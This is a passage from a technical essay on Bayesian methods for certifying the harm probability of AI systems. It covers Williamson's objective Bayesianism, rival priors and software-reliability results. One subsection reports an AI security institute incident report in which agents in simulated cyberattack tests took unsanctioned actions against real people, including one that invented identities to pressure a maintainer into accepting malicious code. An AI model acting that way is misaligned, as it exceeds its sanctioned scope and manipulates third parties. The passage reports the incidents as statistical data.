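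- *Equivocation.* Her credences should otherwise be equivocal, and come near 0 or 1 only where the other two norms force them to.

In earlier papers he calls the first two norms probability and calibration. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo repeats one of his examples of calibration in her blog post *Bayesian philosophers vs Bayesian statisticians* (Mayo, 2021). In a random sample of a hundred 21-year-olds, 17 develop a cough, which is evidence that the chance of a 21-year-old developing one is about 0.17. Someone who knows only that Cheesewright is 21 should then believe to degree 0.17 that Cheesewright will get a cough. Philosophers call this step from a general chance to a particular case direct inference.

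The convex hull of a set contains its members and all their weighted averages. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016), which compares Williamson's theory with a rival, explains why he needs it. Suppose an assessor knows that a hidden fault is either present or absent, so the chance of its presence is 1 or 0. If her credence had to equal one of these chances, she would have to be certain one way or the other. The hull contains every number from 0 to 1, so she can choose 1/2.

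To measure equivocation, Williamson lists the N most detailed cases that the person's language can describe. The "equivocator" gives each a probability of 1/N, and the distance of a probability function P from it is

Σ P ln(P / (1/N)) = ln N − H(P)

where H is Shannon's entropy. The closest function to the equivocator is therefore the one with the greatest entropy.

Sometimes no permitted function is the most equivocal. If the evidence shows that a chance is strictly below 0.3, for example, every permitted credence has another one between it and 0.3. Williamson therefore asks only for credences that are "sufficiently" equivocal, and practical considerations determine how equivocal is enough. He doesn't claim that evidence always fixes a unique credence. According to *Invariant Equivocation*, he holds that objectivity comes in degrees and claims only that his theory is more objective than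 its competitors.

### The argument from worst-case loss

Philosophers usually defend the three norms separately. Someone whose credences break the laws of probability can face a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and someone who keeps betting at odds that differ from a known chance will lose in the long run. Equivocation limits the worst expected loss. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson (2013) try to derive all three norms from worst-case loss alone.

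They start with someone who must decide how strongly to believe things before she knows what will depend on those beliefs. They make four assumptions about the loss she should expect by default:

1. Full belief in a true proposition costs nothing.
2. The loss grows as her belief in a true proposition falls.
3. The loss from a proposition depends only on how strongly she believes that proposition.
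4. If she regards two subjects as independent, the loss from a truth about both is the sum of the separate losses.

Only a logarithmic loss satisfies all four assumptions. By the third, the loss is some function f(x) of the degree of belief x. If she believes two unrelated truths to degrees x and y, she believes their conjunction to degree xy, and the fourth assumption requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). With the first two assumptions, this makes the loss −k ln x, where the positive constant k only sets the unit. With k = 1, the loss is 0.69 for a belief of 0.5 in a truth, 4.6 for a belief of 0.01, and infinite for a belief of zero.

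She can now calculate her expected loss under each chance function that the evidence leaves open, and find the highest. Landes and Williamson prove, without assuming that her beliefs are probabilities, that the beliefs that minimize this worst-case loss obey the laws of probability, lie in the convex hull, and have the greatest entropy in it, provided that some function in the hull attains the maximum.

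The harm problem is simple enough to check by hand. Let c be the credence in harm on the next demand, and suppose the evidence shows only that the chance θ lies between 0 and some bound u, where u is less than 1/2. The expected loss is

−θ ln c − (1 − θ) ln(1 − c)

For any c below 1/2, the expected loss grows with θ, so the worst case is θ = u. If θ equals u, the loss is lowest when c also equals u. Credences of 1/2 or more have a higher worst-case loss, of at least 0.69. The assessor should therefore give harm a credence equal to the upper bound. Moving to the convex hull does not raise the worst-case loss, because expected loss is linear in θ, so an average of possible chances is never worse than the worst of them.

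The argument depends heavily on caring only about the worst case. As an illustration, let u be one in a thousand.

| Credence in harm | Expected loss if θ = u | Expected loss if θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |
| u/2 | 0.0081 | 0.0005 |

The assessor could halve her best-case loss by accepting a worst-case loss about 2% higher. Someone who thinks the system is probably much safer than the bound would gladly make this trade, and the four assumptions about loss don't imply that she would be wrong.

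A second difficulty is deciding which entropy to use. To show that beliefs must be probabilities, Landes and Williamson have to score all of a person's beliefs, including those about combinations of cases. They add up losses over many partitions of the possibilities, and the weights on those partitions can be chosen in different ways. Different weights give different generalized entropies, which can lead to different credences. Shannon's entropy corresponds to scoring only the finest partition, so it leaves out some beliefs. Landes and Williamson recover it as a limit of the other entropies.

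They prefer Shannon's version because adding unrelated propositions to the language doesn't change its results. In one of their examples, an entropy that counts every proposition once gives the first of four cases a probability of 0.519. Adding a yes-or-no proposition about which nothing is known changes that probability to 0.502. They conjecture that Shannon's entropy is the only suitable one that avoids such changes. When the only cases are harm and no harm, every version selects u, so the certificate doesn't depend on the conjecture.

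The certificate depends on the form of the loss. Landes and Williamson defend logarithmic loss as a default for someone who does not know the true losses. If she does know them, they write, she should arguably minimize their worst case instead. Regulators usually know something about the stakes, such as how the harm of certifying a dangerous system compares with the harm of rejecting a safe one. To get around this, Landes and Williamson suggest reading the four assumptions as describing the inaccuracy of a belief, not the practical loss it leads to. A critic can then ask why inaccuracy should have exactly this form.

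### Recomputing instead of updating

Bayesians normally update by conditionalization, which means that after learning E, a person's new credence in A is her old credence in A given E. In his 2010 book, Williamson uses an example from the artificial intelligence literature to argue that this can go wrong.

An agent is certain that Peterson is either a Swede or a Norwegian, and has a credence of 0.2 that he is a Swede. She also has a credence of 0.2 in the statement that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. Her credence is 0.1 that the statement is true and Peterson is a Swede, and 0.1 that it is true and he is a Norwegian. If she then learns that the statement is true, conditionalization gives a credence of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, that Peterson is a Swede. Williamson's norms give 0.8, which he thinks is clearly right.

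Some readers of the book thought that 0.5 was right. In their view, the even division shows that the agent already had other information about Peterson, which the answer of 0.8 ignores. If she had regarded him as a randomly chosen Scandinavian, she would have divided the 0.2 into 0.16 and 0.04, and conditionalization would also have given 0.8. Williamson replied that the example needs no assumption of random sampling. He argued that someone who learns only the share of Swedes should by default set her credence to that share, but the subjective Bayesian's norms allow her conditional credence to be almost anything. If it isn't 0.8, conditionalizing gives her an irrational credence.

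Both sides have a point, but about different agents. If the agent has heard Peterson speak Norwegian at home, she ignores relevant evidence by holding a credence of 0.8. Williamson would agree, since he insists in *Why Frequentists and Bayesians Need Each Other* (Williamson, 2011) that calibration must respect the total evidence. If she has no such information, her mistake was dividing her credence evenly at the start. The example therefore supports restricting initial credences at least as strongly as it counts against conditionalization.

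Williamson also made a more general argument in a reply to Mayo: plausible uses of direct inference make the standard Bayesian framework inconsistent, while his own version can accommodate them. He lists a 2022 paper on direct inference among the recent arguments for his approach.

Landes and Williamson, citing Seidenfeld, note that recomputation often agrees with conditionalization when the new evidence only rules possibilities in or out. But a test record usually also changes which chances the assessor considers possible.

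### When the credence equals the bound

Suppose a system has handled 3,000 demands without harm. This record is shorter than the running case's 10,000 so that the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of harm is almost exactly one in a thousand. If the assessor treats that bound as established, the chance of harm lies between 0 and one in a thousand, and equivocation selects one in a thousand.

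The confidence level therefore determines the credence:

| Confidence level | Credence in harm after 3,000 harmless demands | Credence in harm after 10,000 harmless demands |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 in 1,000 | 0.30 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1.5 in 1,000 | 0.46 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 in 1,000 | 0.69 in 1,000 |

In the running case, the system fails at every confidence level in the table. It would need about 3 million harmless demands to pass at 95% and 6.9 million at 99.9%. It could pass with its existing 10,000 if the assessor chose a confidence level just under 1%.

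A regulator may welcome a rule that always picks the most pessimistic chance in the range. But the rule can assign the same credence to two systems when we know much more about one than the other. Suppose millions of demands have shown that another system's chance of harm is almost exactly one in a thousand. The rule gives it the same credence as the system with 3,000 harmless demands, whose chance could be anything from zero to one in a thousand.

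The pessimism becomes extreme over a series of demands. If the assessor applies the norms to the next 3,000 demands together, the credences with the greatest entropy treat them as independent, each with a probability u of harm, so her credence that all of them will be harmless is (1 − u)^3,000. This equals 5%, because u is defined as the chance of harm per demand at which a run of 3,000 harmless demands has a probability of 5%. After watching the system handle 3,000 demands without harm, she must therefore be 95% confident that it will cause harm at least once in the next 3,000. If she uses a 99.9% confidence bound instead, that figure rises to 99.9%.

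This result is awkward for a theory on which people should avoid extreme beliefs. It also depends on how the problem is described. If the assessor's language contains only the proposition "harm occurs within the next 3,000 demands", her evidence allows any chance between 0 and 0.95, and equivocation selects 1/2.

The series also shows why Williamson cannot simply conditionalize. Suppose the next 3,000 demands are harmless. Because the assessor treated the demands as independent, conditionalizing on them leaves her credence at 1 in 1,000. If she recomputes from all 6,000 demands, her credence falls to 1 in 2,000. Recomputing lets her learn from the new demands, but she has to abandon the prediction she made earlier from the same model.

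### The choice of confidence level

Williamson's norms don't fix the confidence level. A decision-maker can choose it by weighing the consequences of error, but then two regulators with the same evidence and different priorities will report different credences in harm.

Responding to Mayo (2021) in *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, Williamson accepts a similar dependence for the reference class, the group of past cases from which someone estimates a chance. A narrower class resembles the next case more closely but contains less data, so the interval is wider. He thinks the choice between estimates is partly a personal judgement that depends on what the estimate is for and on the person's utilities. If only 300 of the 3,000 demands involved payments and the next demand does too, the assessor can use the whole clean record and get a 95% bound of one in a thousand,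 or use just the 300 and get a 95% bound of about one in a hundred.

Mayo objects mainly to the step from a confidence level to a credence. She thinks it is a fallacy to transfer a procedure's success rate to one particular interval. Two studies can produce 95% intervals that do not overlap. If someone believed each to degree 0.95, their credences in two incompatible claims would add up to 1.9. In her view, the error rate instead indicates how well a study has tested a claim.

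Williamson's remedy is to assess the total evidence afresh, so that someone who has seen both studies no longer relies on either interval alone. *Why Frequentists and Bayesians Need Each Other* also restricts the step to intervals that lie entirely between 0 and 1, because an interval that includes impossible values may deserve more credence than its confidence level suggests. The harm interval passes this test, but it also relies on the assumption that the demands are independent and share one chance. For Williamson, such an assumption is part of the evidence as long as the assessor takes it for granted, and she must withdraw it if later evidence gives her reason to doubt it. This is a sensible account of inquiry, but it means that the evidence in a certificate can include an untested modelling assumption.

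An assessor who accepts 0.95 as a credence still has 0.05 left over, which the calculation that gave one in a thousand leaves out. If she includes it and has no other information, she must allow that θ could be anything up to 1 in the remaining case. Her credence in harm could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about one in twenty, and equivocation selects this value.

She could also apply the step at every confidence level at once. For each value t, she would then give a credence of at most (1 − t)^3,000 to the claim that θ is above t. Her average for θ is therefore at most 1/3,001, and equivocation selects 0.33 in 1,000. This removes the arbitrary choice of level, and the answer is a third of the 95% figure. But the method closely resembles the fiducial argument of the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who tried to get probabilities for unknown quantities from data without a prior.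 Williamson calls that argument highly controversial and prefers not to rely on it.

So the same record of 3,000 harmless demands supports a credence of one in twenty, one in a thousand or one in three thousand, depending on how the assessor handles the confidence statement.

### Dependence on the language

The assessor's credence in harm equals the upper bound only if her language divides the possibilities into harm and no harm. If it instead distinguishes 10,000 basic cases, one of which is harm, the equivocator gives harm a probability of one in 10,000. The evidence allows any chance up to one in a thousand, so she can adopt the equivocator unchanged, and her credence is a tenth of the bound.

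In general, if harm is one of N cases, the credence is the smaller of 1/N and u, so the record has no effect until it pushes u below 1/N. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the assessor's credence starts at one in 10,000 and stays there for the first 30,000 harmless demands. If harm were one of a million cases, the credence would be at the certificate's limit before any testing, and about 3 million harmless demands would not lower it.

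This is consistent with the claim that Shannon's entropy is unaffected by new vocabulary, which covers only propositions that divide every case in the same way. If an assessor adds "it is raining" to a language that contains only harm and no harm, each splits into two cases and the credence in harm is still u. A developer therefore cannot lower the credence with irrelevant additions of this kind. It falls when the language divides the harmless possibilities more finely than the harmful ones, as with the invoice system that caused harm only when 20 conditions all held.

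Williamson builds this dependence on language into the equivocation norm, which refers explicitly to the finest possibilities that the agent's language can express. One defence is that no useful rule can avoid some such dependence, as Halpern and Koller showed. *Invariant Equivocation* adds that the number of possibilities an agent recognizes depends on her evidence, so the dependence reflects what she knows rather than an arbitrary choice.

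The defence is reasonable for a person forming her own beliefs, because her concepts come from experience of the subject. But whoever drafts the safety case chooses the certificate's language, and Williamson's rule treats a list of 10,000 outcomes the same way whether it reflects years of engineering knowledge or was put together in a few hours.

### Masterton's rival rule

Masterton (2015), in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian*, keeps the idea that credences should match the evidence about chances but changes what the assessor equivocates over. In his version, she spreads her belief evenly over the possible chances, and her credence in an event is the average of its chance. If θ lies between 0 and u, the even distribution has a density of 1/u, and the credence in harm is

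∫₀ᵘ θ × (1/u) dθ = u/2

After 3,000 harmless demands, this is 0.5 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. It still rises with the confidence level, but it is no longer at the edge of the permitted range.

*Invariant Equivocation* shows that Masterton's credence is the centre of mass of the set of possible chance functions, at least when there is no further evidence about which are more probable. It also proves that for any closed and convex set that excludes the equivocator, Williamson's rule selects a point on the boundary. The harm credence that equals its bound is an example. The paper argues that a point inside the set is the more natural choice for estimating a chance. It quotes the logician Jeff Paris, a leading defender of the method, who says that maximum entropy probabilities are degrees of belief and not estimates of objective probabilities. A regulator who reads a certificate as a statement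 of how often harm will happen wants an estimate of objective probability.

Williamson's rule and Masterton's differ on a coin that comes from one of three machines. The chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 for coins from machine A, between 0.54 and 0.72 for machine B, and between 0.68 and 0.84 for machine C. Williamson's rule gives heads a credence of 0.5, the same as if the coin could only have come from machine A. Masterton's gives about two-thirds.

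Now suppose there are 50 machines of type C and one each of types A and B. Neither answer changes, because the set of possible chances is the same. *Invariant Equivocation* therefore proposes spreading belief evenly over the 52 machines, then over the chances within each, which gives 0.75. A defender of Williamson could add the machines to the language. Maximizing entropy then gives about 0.67, which is better than 0.5 but below every chance a type C machine can produce.

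Williamson's general worry about this approach is what he calls the uncertainty escalator. If people must consider probabilities of chances, they may also have to consider probabilities of those probabilities, and so on without end. *Invariant Equivocation* proves that once the assessor equivocates at a level above all her evidence, going to a higher level doesn't change Masterton's answer.

Masterton's rule has its own weakness, which is that adding irrelevant propositions to the language changes the credence. If the language distinguishes only harm from no harm, the credence is u/2. Adding "it is raining" creates four cases and, when u is small, raises the credence to about 2u/3. A second irrelevant proposition raises it to about 4u/5, and a third to about 8u/9. As more are added, the credence approaches u, which is Williamson's answer. Mathematicians have a version of the centre-of-mass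 rule that such additions don't affect, but for closed and convex sets that exclude the equivocator, it too selects a point on the boundary.

*Invariant Equivocation* finds Williamson's and Masterton's methods evenly matched when the language is expanded. Williamson's credences stay the same when irrelevant propositions are added but, on the paper's mild assumptions, change when hypotheses about chances are added. Masterton's change in the first case but not in the second. The paper favours Masterton's centre-of-mass method in most circumstances but acknowledges that it has no conclusive argument for it.

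The second change is hard to avoid for a harm certificate, because the certificate's claim that θ is below one in a million is a hypothesis about a chance, and the assessor's language must include such hypotheses. By the paper's reasoning, Williamson's own norm would then lead her to u/2. She would also face the choice of parameterization again. An even spread over θ gives the figure of 0.5 in 1,000, but an even spread over the logarithm of θ, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, gives 0.07 in 1,000.

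## How much the prior decides when no harm has been observed

The usual answer to worries about priors is that data will eventually outweigh them. If two assessors start with different priors and see the same long record, their posteriors normally converge. Subjective Bayesians can use this convergence to explain how scientists can come to agree without a rule for choosing priors.

Convergence happens because a long record usually gives the likelihood a narrow peak. Suppose a system causes harm on 1,000 of 10,000 demands. The likelihood, θ^1,000 (1 − θ)^9,000, is highest at θ = 0.1 and is below 1% of that height at 0.09 and 0.11. Almost all the posterior lies between those two values, so only the prior's shape within that range matters, and most priors are nearly flat there.

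A record of n demands without harm gives the likelihood (1 − θ)^n, which has no such peak. In the running case it hardly varies for θ up to ten in a million, so the posterior keeps nearly the same shape as the prior there. A uniform prior makes θ nine times as likely to lie between one and ten in a million as below one in a million, and the record lowers that ratio to 8.6. Under the Jeffreys prior, the record lowers the ratio from 2.2 to 2.1.

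### Ten incidents in 122 test runs

A recent set of AI tests produced a record that does contain events. *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes 122 runs of simulated cyberattacks used to test what AI models can do. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so these events count as unsanctioned actions and not as harms.

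The uniform prior gives a mean probability of 11/124, or 8.9%, that a run will include such an action. The Jeffreys prior gives 10.5/123, or 8.5%. A log-uniform prior from one in a trillion to 1 gives 8.1%. The choice among these priors has almost no practical importance.

All three calculations treat the runs as identical, independent trials, but they were neither. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. Mistakes in some prompts made it seem that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, when in fact it could. Some agents also found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one run could affect another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the figures do not describe the models as the public uses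 them.

Separating the models removes one of these differences. It also makes the prior matter more, because some models have few events or none.

| Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Jeffreys prior | Mean, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 10 | 8.9% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Mythos 5 (43) | 9 | 22.2% | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (35) | 1 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
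| The other five models (44) | 0 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

AISI ran Mythos 5 about as often as the group of five other models, which had no events. Across priors, the highest estimate for Mythos 5 is less than 10% above the lowest, but for the group the highest is about 23 times the lowest. The prior's influence depends mainly on the number of events rather than trials.

### Ten thousand harmless demands

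In the running case, the same three priors lead to very different certificates.

| | Uniform | Jeffreys | Log-uniform from 10⁻¹² to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before testing that θ is below one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.06% | 50% |
| The same credence after 10,000 harmless demands | 1% | 11% | 77% |
| Mean harm probability | 100 in a million | 50 in a million | 5.6 in a million |
| 95% upper limit on θ | 300 in a million | 192 in a million | 31 in a million |
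| Probability that the next 10,000 demands are harmless | 50% | 71% | 96% |
| Harmless demands needed for 95% credence that θ is below one in a million | 3.0 million | 1.9 million | 0.4 million |

Even the assessor with the uniform prior learns from the record. Her credence that the system meets the limit rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, a factor of 10,000, because the record rules out the large values of θ that held nearly all of her initial weight. The assessor with the log-uniform prior put half his weight below the limit from the start, so the same record could at most double his credence.

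His result also depends on where his prior begins. If the range starts at one in a billion, his credence after the test is 63%, and if it starts at one in a quadrillion, it is 84%. He cannot use the record to choose between these ranges, because systems with harm probabilities of one in a billion and one in a quadrillion would both almost certainly produce that record.

With enough testing, the assessors will agree on whether the system passes. After 10 million harmless demands, all three would have more than 99.99% credence that θ is below the limit. They would still disagree about how safe the system is, because the mean harm probability under the uniform prior would be 11 times the mean under the log-uniform prior. A certificate that only places θ below a limit is therefore less sensitive to the prior than one that gives an estimate of θ, if the number of harmless demands is several times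 the reciprocal of the limit.

### The rule of succession and the Haldane prior

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior to derive the rule of succession. If an event has occurred x times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (x + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. The prior has the same effect as two extra trials, one in which the event occurred and one in which it did not.

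The probability that the next m demands will all be harmless comes from averaging (1 − θ)^m over the posterior:

∫ (1 − θ)^(n+m) dθ / ∫ (1 − θ)^n dθ = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is very close to 1/2, whatever the length of the record.

Both results belong to a wider pattern. Near θ = 0, many priors behave like the power θ^(a−1), where a is a positive number. For the uniform prior a is 1, and for the Jeffreys prior it is 1/2. After a long record of n harmless demands, the mean harm probability is approximately a/n, and the probability of m more harmless demands is approximately

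(n / (n + m))^a

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) gives the exact posterior mean for a Beta(a, b) prior after S events in n trials as (S + a)/(n + a + b). The number a therefore works like a count of imaginary harms that the prior adds to the record. If S is zero, the numerator comes entirely from the prior and the data affect only the denominator.

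For 10,000 harmless demands to bring the mean down to one in a million, a must be about 0.01. The prior Beta(0.01, 0.01) achieves this by putting almost all its weight very close to 0 or 1. Before any testing, it gives a 44% credence that θ is below one in a million. The first harmless demand raises that credence to 87% by nearly eliminating the values close to 1, and the remaining 9,999 raise it only to 96%.

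The Haldane prior is the limiting case, with a and b set to zero. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed it in the 1930s, and Jaynes derived the same measure, proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), from his population in total confusion. The prior seems attractive for an opinion-free certificate because it adds no imaginary harms. After h harms in n demands, the posterior is Beta(h, n − h), and its mean is the observed share of harms, h/n.

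If h is zero, however, the posterior has infinite total weight, which is why Jaynes's measure failed in the running case. The posterior behaves like 1/θ near zero no matter how large n is, so more harmless demands do not help. Cutting off the range of θ at some small value makes the total finite, but the credence that θ is below the limit then depends on the cut-off and approaches 100% as the cut-off approaches zero.

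A clean record does not reveal the order of magnitude of θ, so a defender of the Haldane prior could argue that this result accurately reflects the evidence. But a regulator still has to decide on the certificate and cannot get a probability from this prior.

### How often the upper limits hold

We can compare the priors without asking what anyone believes by checking their coverage, which is how often their upper limits lie above the true θ. The 95% Jeffreys limit had 86% coverage when the harm probability θ was 2 in 10,000, but its coverage is lowest at a slightly smaller θ.

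After 10,000 harmless demands, the 95% Jeffreys limit is 1.92 in 10,000. Consider a system whose θ is barely above this. It has a probability of e^(−1.92), or 14.7%, of completing the test without harm, in which case the limit is below θ. If it causes at least one harm, the limit is at least 3.9 in 10,000, which is above θ. The limit is therefore above θ in 85.3% of tests.

The same calculation gives a minimum of about 95% for the uniform prior. Its limit is almost the same as the exact confidence bound for a record without events, which Chang gives as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error rate. For the log-uniform prior, the minimum is 26%. If a system's harm probability is just above 31 in a million, about three-quarters of tests will end without harm, and after each of those the assessor will report a limit that is too low.

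An assessor who believes in the log-uniform prior can reply that the limits are right exactly 95% of the time when averaged over that prior, because they are right more often than that at some values of θ and less often at others. The limits would therefore be right 95% of the time in practice if the harm probabilities of real systems were spread evenly over orders of magnitude. But this defense makes the prior a factual claim about the systems that developers submit, and nobody can confirm that claim from the record of one system.

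Priors based on expert judgement can do even worse. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (Xue, Zito and Miller, 2024) considers an assessor who expects a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and chooses a beta prior with that mean, counting as much as ten observations. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor observes 100 trials, the 95% interval contains the true value only about 10% of the time. This is because most of the prior's weight is extremely close to zero, and a few larger values pull up the mean. When no event occurs, as happens in 90% of such tests, the interval reaches only to about 3 in 100,000.

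Xue and colleagues recommend choosing the beta distribution whose density is highest at the expected value, given a chosen measure of spread. In their example, this prior gives good coverage over a wide range of true probabilities. The method helps an expert express a judgement accurately, but someone still has to supply the expected value. Their work also shows that an assessor can hold a strong opinion by accident, because a prior equivalent to only ten observations sounds weak.

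### How many harms it takes to agree

Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, prove a theorem about how much data an assessor needs to estimate a very small probability reliably. It covers priors that are continuous and positive between 0 and 1 and behave like a power function at each end, including the uniform and Jeffreys priors. For each such prior and each tolerance ε, there is a number N such that if nθ, the expected number of events in n observations, is at least N, then with probability at least 1 − ε the posterior mean is within a fraction ε of the true θ.

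The product nθ is the expected number of harms in the test. N does not depend on θ, so a rarer harm requires more demands but not more expected harms. An earlier theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave a much weaker guarantee, because the expected number of harms it required grew in proportion to 1/θ.

For the uniform prior, the proof allows N = 2/ε³, so 2,000 expected harms are enough for an assessor who wants an estimate within 10% of θ with 90% probability. This figure is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that about 270 are enough. A system exactly at the certificate's limit would need about 270 million demands to reach that number.

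The condition on nθ cannot be weakened. With a uniform prior, the estimate after n demands is never below 1/(n + 2). After 10,000 demands, the estimate for a system whose true probability of harm is at the limit of one in a million is therefore at least about 100 times too high. Fudenberg and colleagues show that every prior covered by the theorem puts a similar lower bound on the estimate.

N also depends on the prior, so no length of record guarantees that all assessors will agree. If a prior's density vanishes exponentially fast near zero, no N exists. One example is a density proportional to e^(−1/θ), which gives almost no weight to very small harm probabilities. After 10,000 harmless demands, an assessor with this prior still has a mean harm probability of about 1 in 100. Reducing it to one in a million would take about a trillion harmless demands.

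The theorem extends to comparisons. A doctor choosing between routine surgery and a new drug may care less about the exact probability of a rare complication than about which treatment is safer. Fudenberg and colleagues show that she will rarely mistake a clearly riskier drug for the safer option if enough patients receive each treatment and the expected number of complications from the drug exceeds a constant. A regulator comparing a new AI system with the one it would replace could use the same result.

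For minor harms such as wrongly rejected invoices, a company may well collect enough cases to estimate θ reliably from the data. For severe harms the theorem is little help, because the estimate becomes reliable only after so much testing that people should expect many such harms to occur along the way. Simulated tests can avoid the actual damage, but the estimate then also depends on how well the simulation matches the world.

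### What testing can support

Safety engineers faced this problem with conventional software long before anyone proposed certificates for AI. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described it in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their immediate concern was a requirement that some equipment in civil aircraft have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, summarise the main result for testing, which is that software that has run for x hours under realistic conditions without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another x hours without failing.

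These even odds come from a uniform prior, and the Jeffreys prior would raise the probability to 71%. But for the aircraft requirement, the choice between the two priors makes no practical difference, because reaching 95% credence would take about 340,000 years of failure-free running with a uniform prior and about 220,000 years with the Jeffreys prior.

Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message still held. They had also examined other evidence, such as good engineering practice and redundant components. All the evidence together supported stronger claims than testing alone, but those claims often fell several orders of magnitude short of what real applications required. Society could then refuse to use the software, use it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding requirement. They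 regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper showed how much failure-free testing each claim needs at each level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible. Other writers often credit the paper with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand, below which nobody can justify a claim, but Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed one.

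An AI developer might be able to do a lot of testing. If a demand takes one minute, a single copy of the system would need 5.7 years to handle 3 million demands, but a thousand copies could do it in about two days. Even a good system might cause harm during the test, however. If θ is one in ten million, a tenth of the permitted value, the system will cause at least one harm in 3 million demands about 26% of the time. After one harm, an assessor with a uniform prior would need about 4.7 million demands in total to reach 95% credence that θ is within the permitted value.

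Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible for ordinary software. Doubts about the testing itself then matter more, such as whether the test oracle, which decides if each result is correct, can be trusted. Suppose that before the running case's test, an assessor has a 1% credence that the oracle would overlook every harm. Such an oracle is certain to report 10,000 harmless demands, while the probability that a working oracle will do so depends on the prior on θ.

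| Prior on θ | Probability of a clean record if the oracle works | Credence after the test that the oracle is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.56% | 64% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻¹² to 1 | 65% | 1.5% |

The assessor with the uniform prior should now be almost certain that the test was worthless, because her prior made a clean record extremely improbable. Most people would not conclude from a clean test that the oracle must be broken. This is a serious objection to treating the uniform prior as a cautious default, even though the prior may look cautious when the assessor considers only θ.

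A natural way to improve on all three priors is to learn from earlier systems. Littlewood and Wright model a family of similar products whose failure probabilities come from a common but unknown distribution. The records of earlier products provide evidence about that distribution, which then serves as the prior for the next product. Even when none of the earlier products has failed, the gain in confidence is modest. An assessor needs data on many products to learn how much they differ, but usually has a lot of data on only a few. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their assumptions are very difficult to validate.

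### Priors that allow for perfection

None of the priors so far gives any weight to θ being exactly zero, so the probability that the system will never cause harm remains zero however long the clean record is. In *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) show that the rule of succession has this consequence for anyone who wants to certify a product or confirm a law of nature. If the first n of N trials have all succeeded, the probability that all N will succeed is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. They point out that this conflicts with the intuition of experimental scientists.

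Harold Jeffreys responded by putting a lump of weight at each end of the range. (This proposal is separate from the prior that bears his name.) Let θ = 0 and θ = 1 each have extra weight k, and spread the remaining 1 − 2k uniformly. After n harmless demands, θ = 1 is impossible, the lump at zero still has weight k, and the spread-out part has shrunk to (1 − 2k)/(n + 1). The probability that the system is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause harm, is therefore

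(n + 1)k / ((n + 1)k + 1 − 2k)

If k is 1/4, this simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + 3). The probability of perfection is 85% after ten harmless demands and 99.98% after 10,000. The mean harm probability is then 0.02 in a million, so the system easily passes. Singpurwalla and Lai also discuss a version that José-Miguel Bernardo based on information theory, which puts half the weight on perfection and none on certain failure. With it, the probability of perfection is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

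This confidence depends heavily on how the prior spreads its weight over nonzero values of θ. Suppose an assessor puts half the weight on θ = 0. After 10,000 harmless demands, the probability of perfection rises to 99.99% if the other half is uniform, 99.4% if it follows the Jeffreys prior Beta(1/2, 1/2), and only 61% if it is log-uniform from one in a trillion to 1. A clean record is strong evidence of perfection if the assessor expected any imperfect system to fail often, but much weaker evidence if an imperfect system might also be extremely reliable.

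In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) start from a 50% probability that a system is perfect and show that a failure-free record can make the assessor almost certain of perfection or barely change her view. If she is certain that an imperfect system fails at least once in 1,000 demands on average, 10,000 failure-free demands raise the probability of perfection to 99.995%. If she says only that there is a 1% probability of a failure rate that high, and allows the remaining 49% to lie arbitrarily close to zero, the same record raises it to just 50.5% in the worst case. Even an infinite failure-free record would then leave her uncertain, because she could never tell a perfect system from one that almost never fails. Zhao and colleagues consider the certainty behind the first figure unreasonable, and they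 devote much of the paper to looking for assumptions between the two.

There is still a good case for giving perfection some weight. A prior that gives it none is just as opinionated, because it rules out perfection before anyone has examined the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest that perfection can be easier to believe than a failure probability of one in a billion. Evidence that a design is simple enough for engineers to get completely right directly supports a claim of perfection, while it is hard to see what would support such a small, precise number. Zhao and colleagues have in mind systems such as the backup channel that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A large AI model that responds to open-ended requests is a much less plausible candidate, although a simple device that limits what the model can do might qualify.

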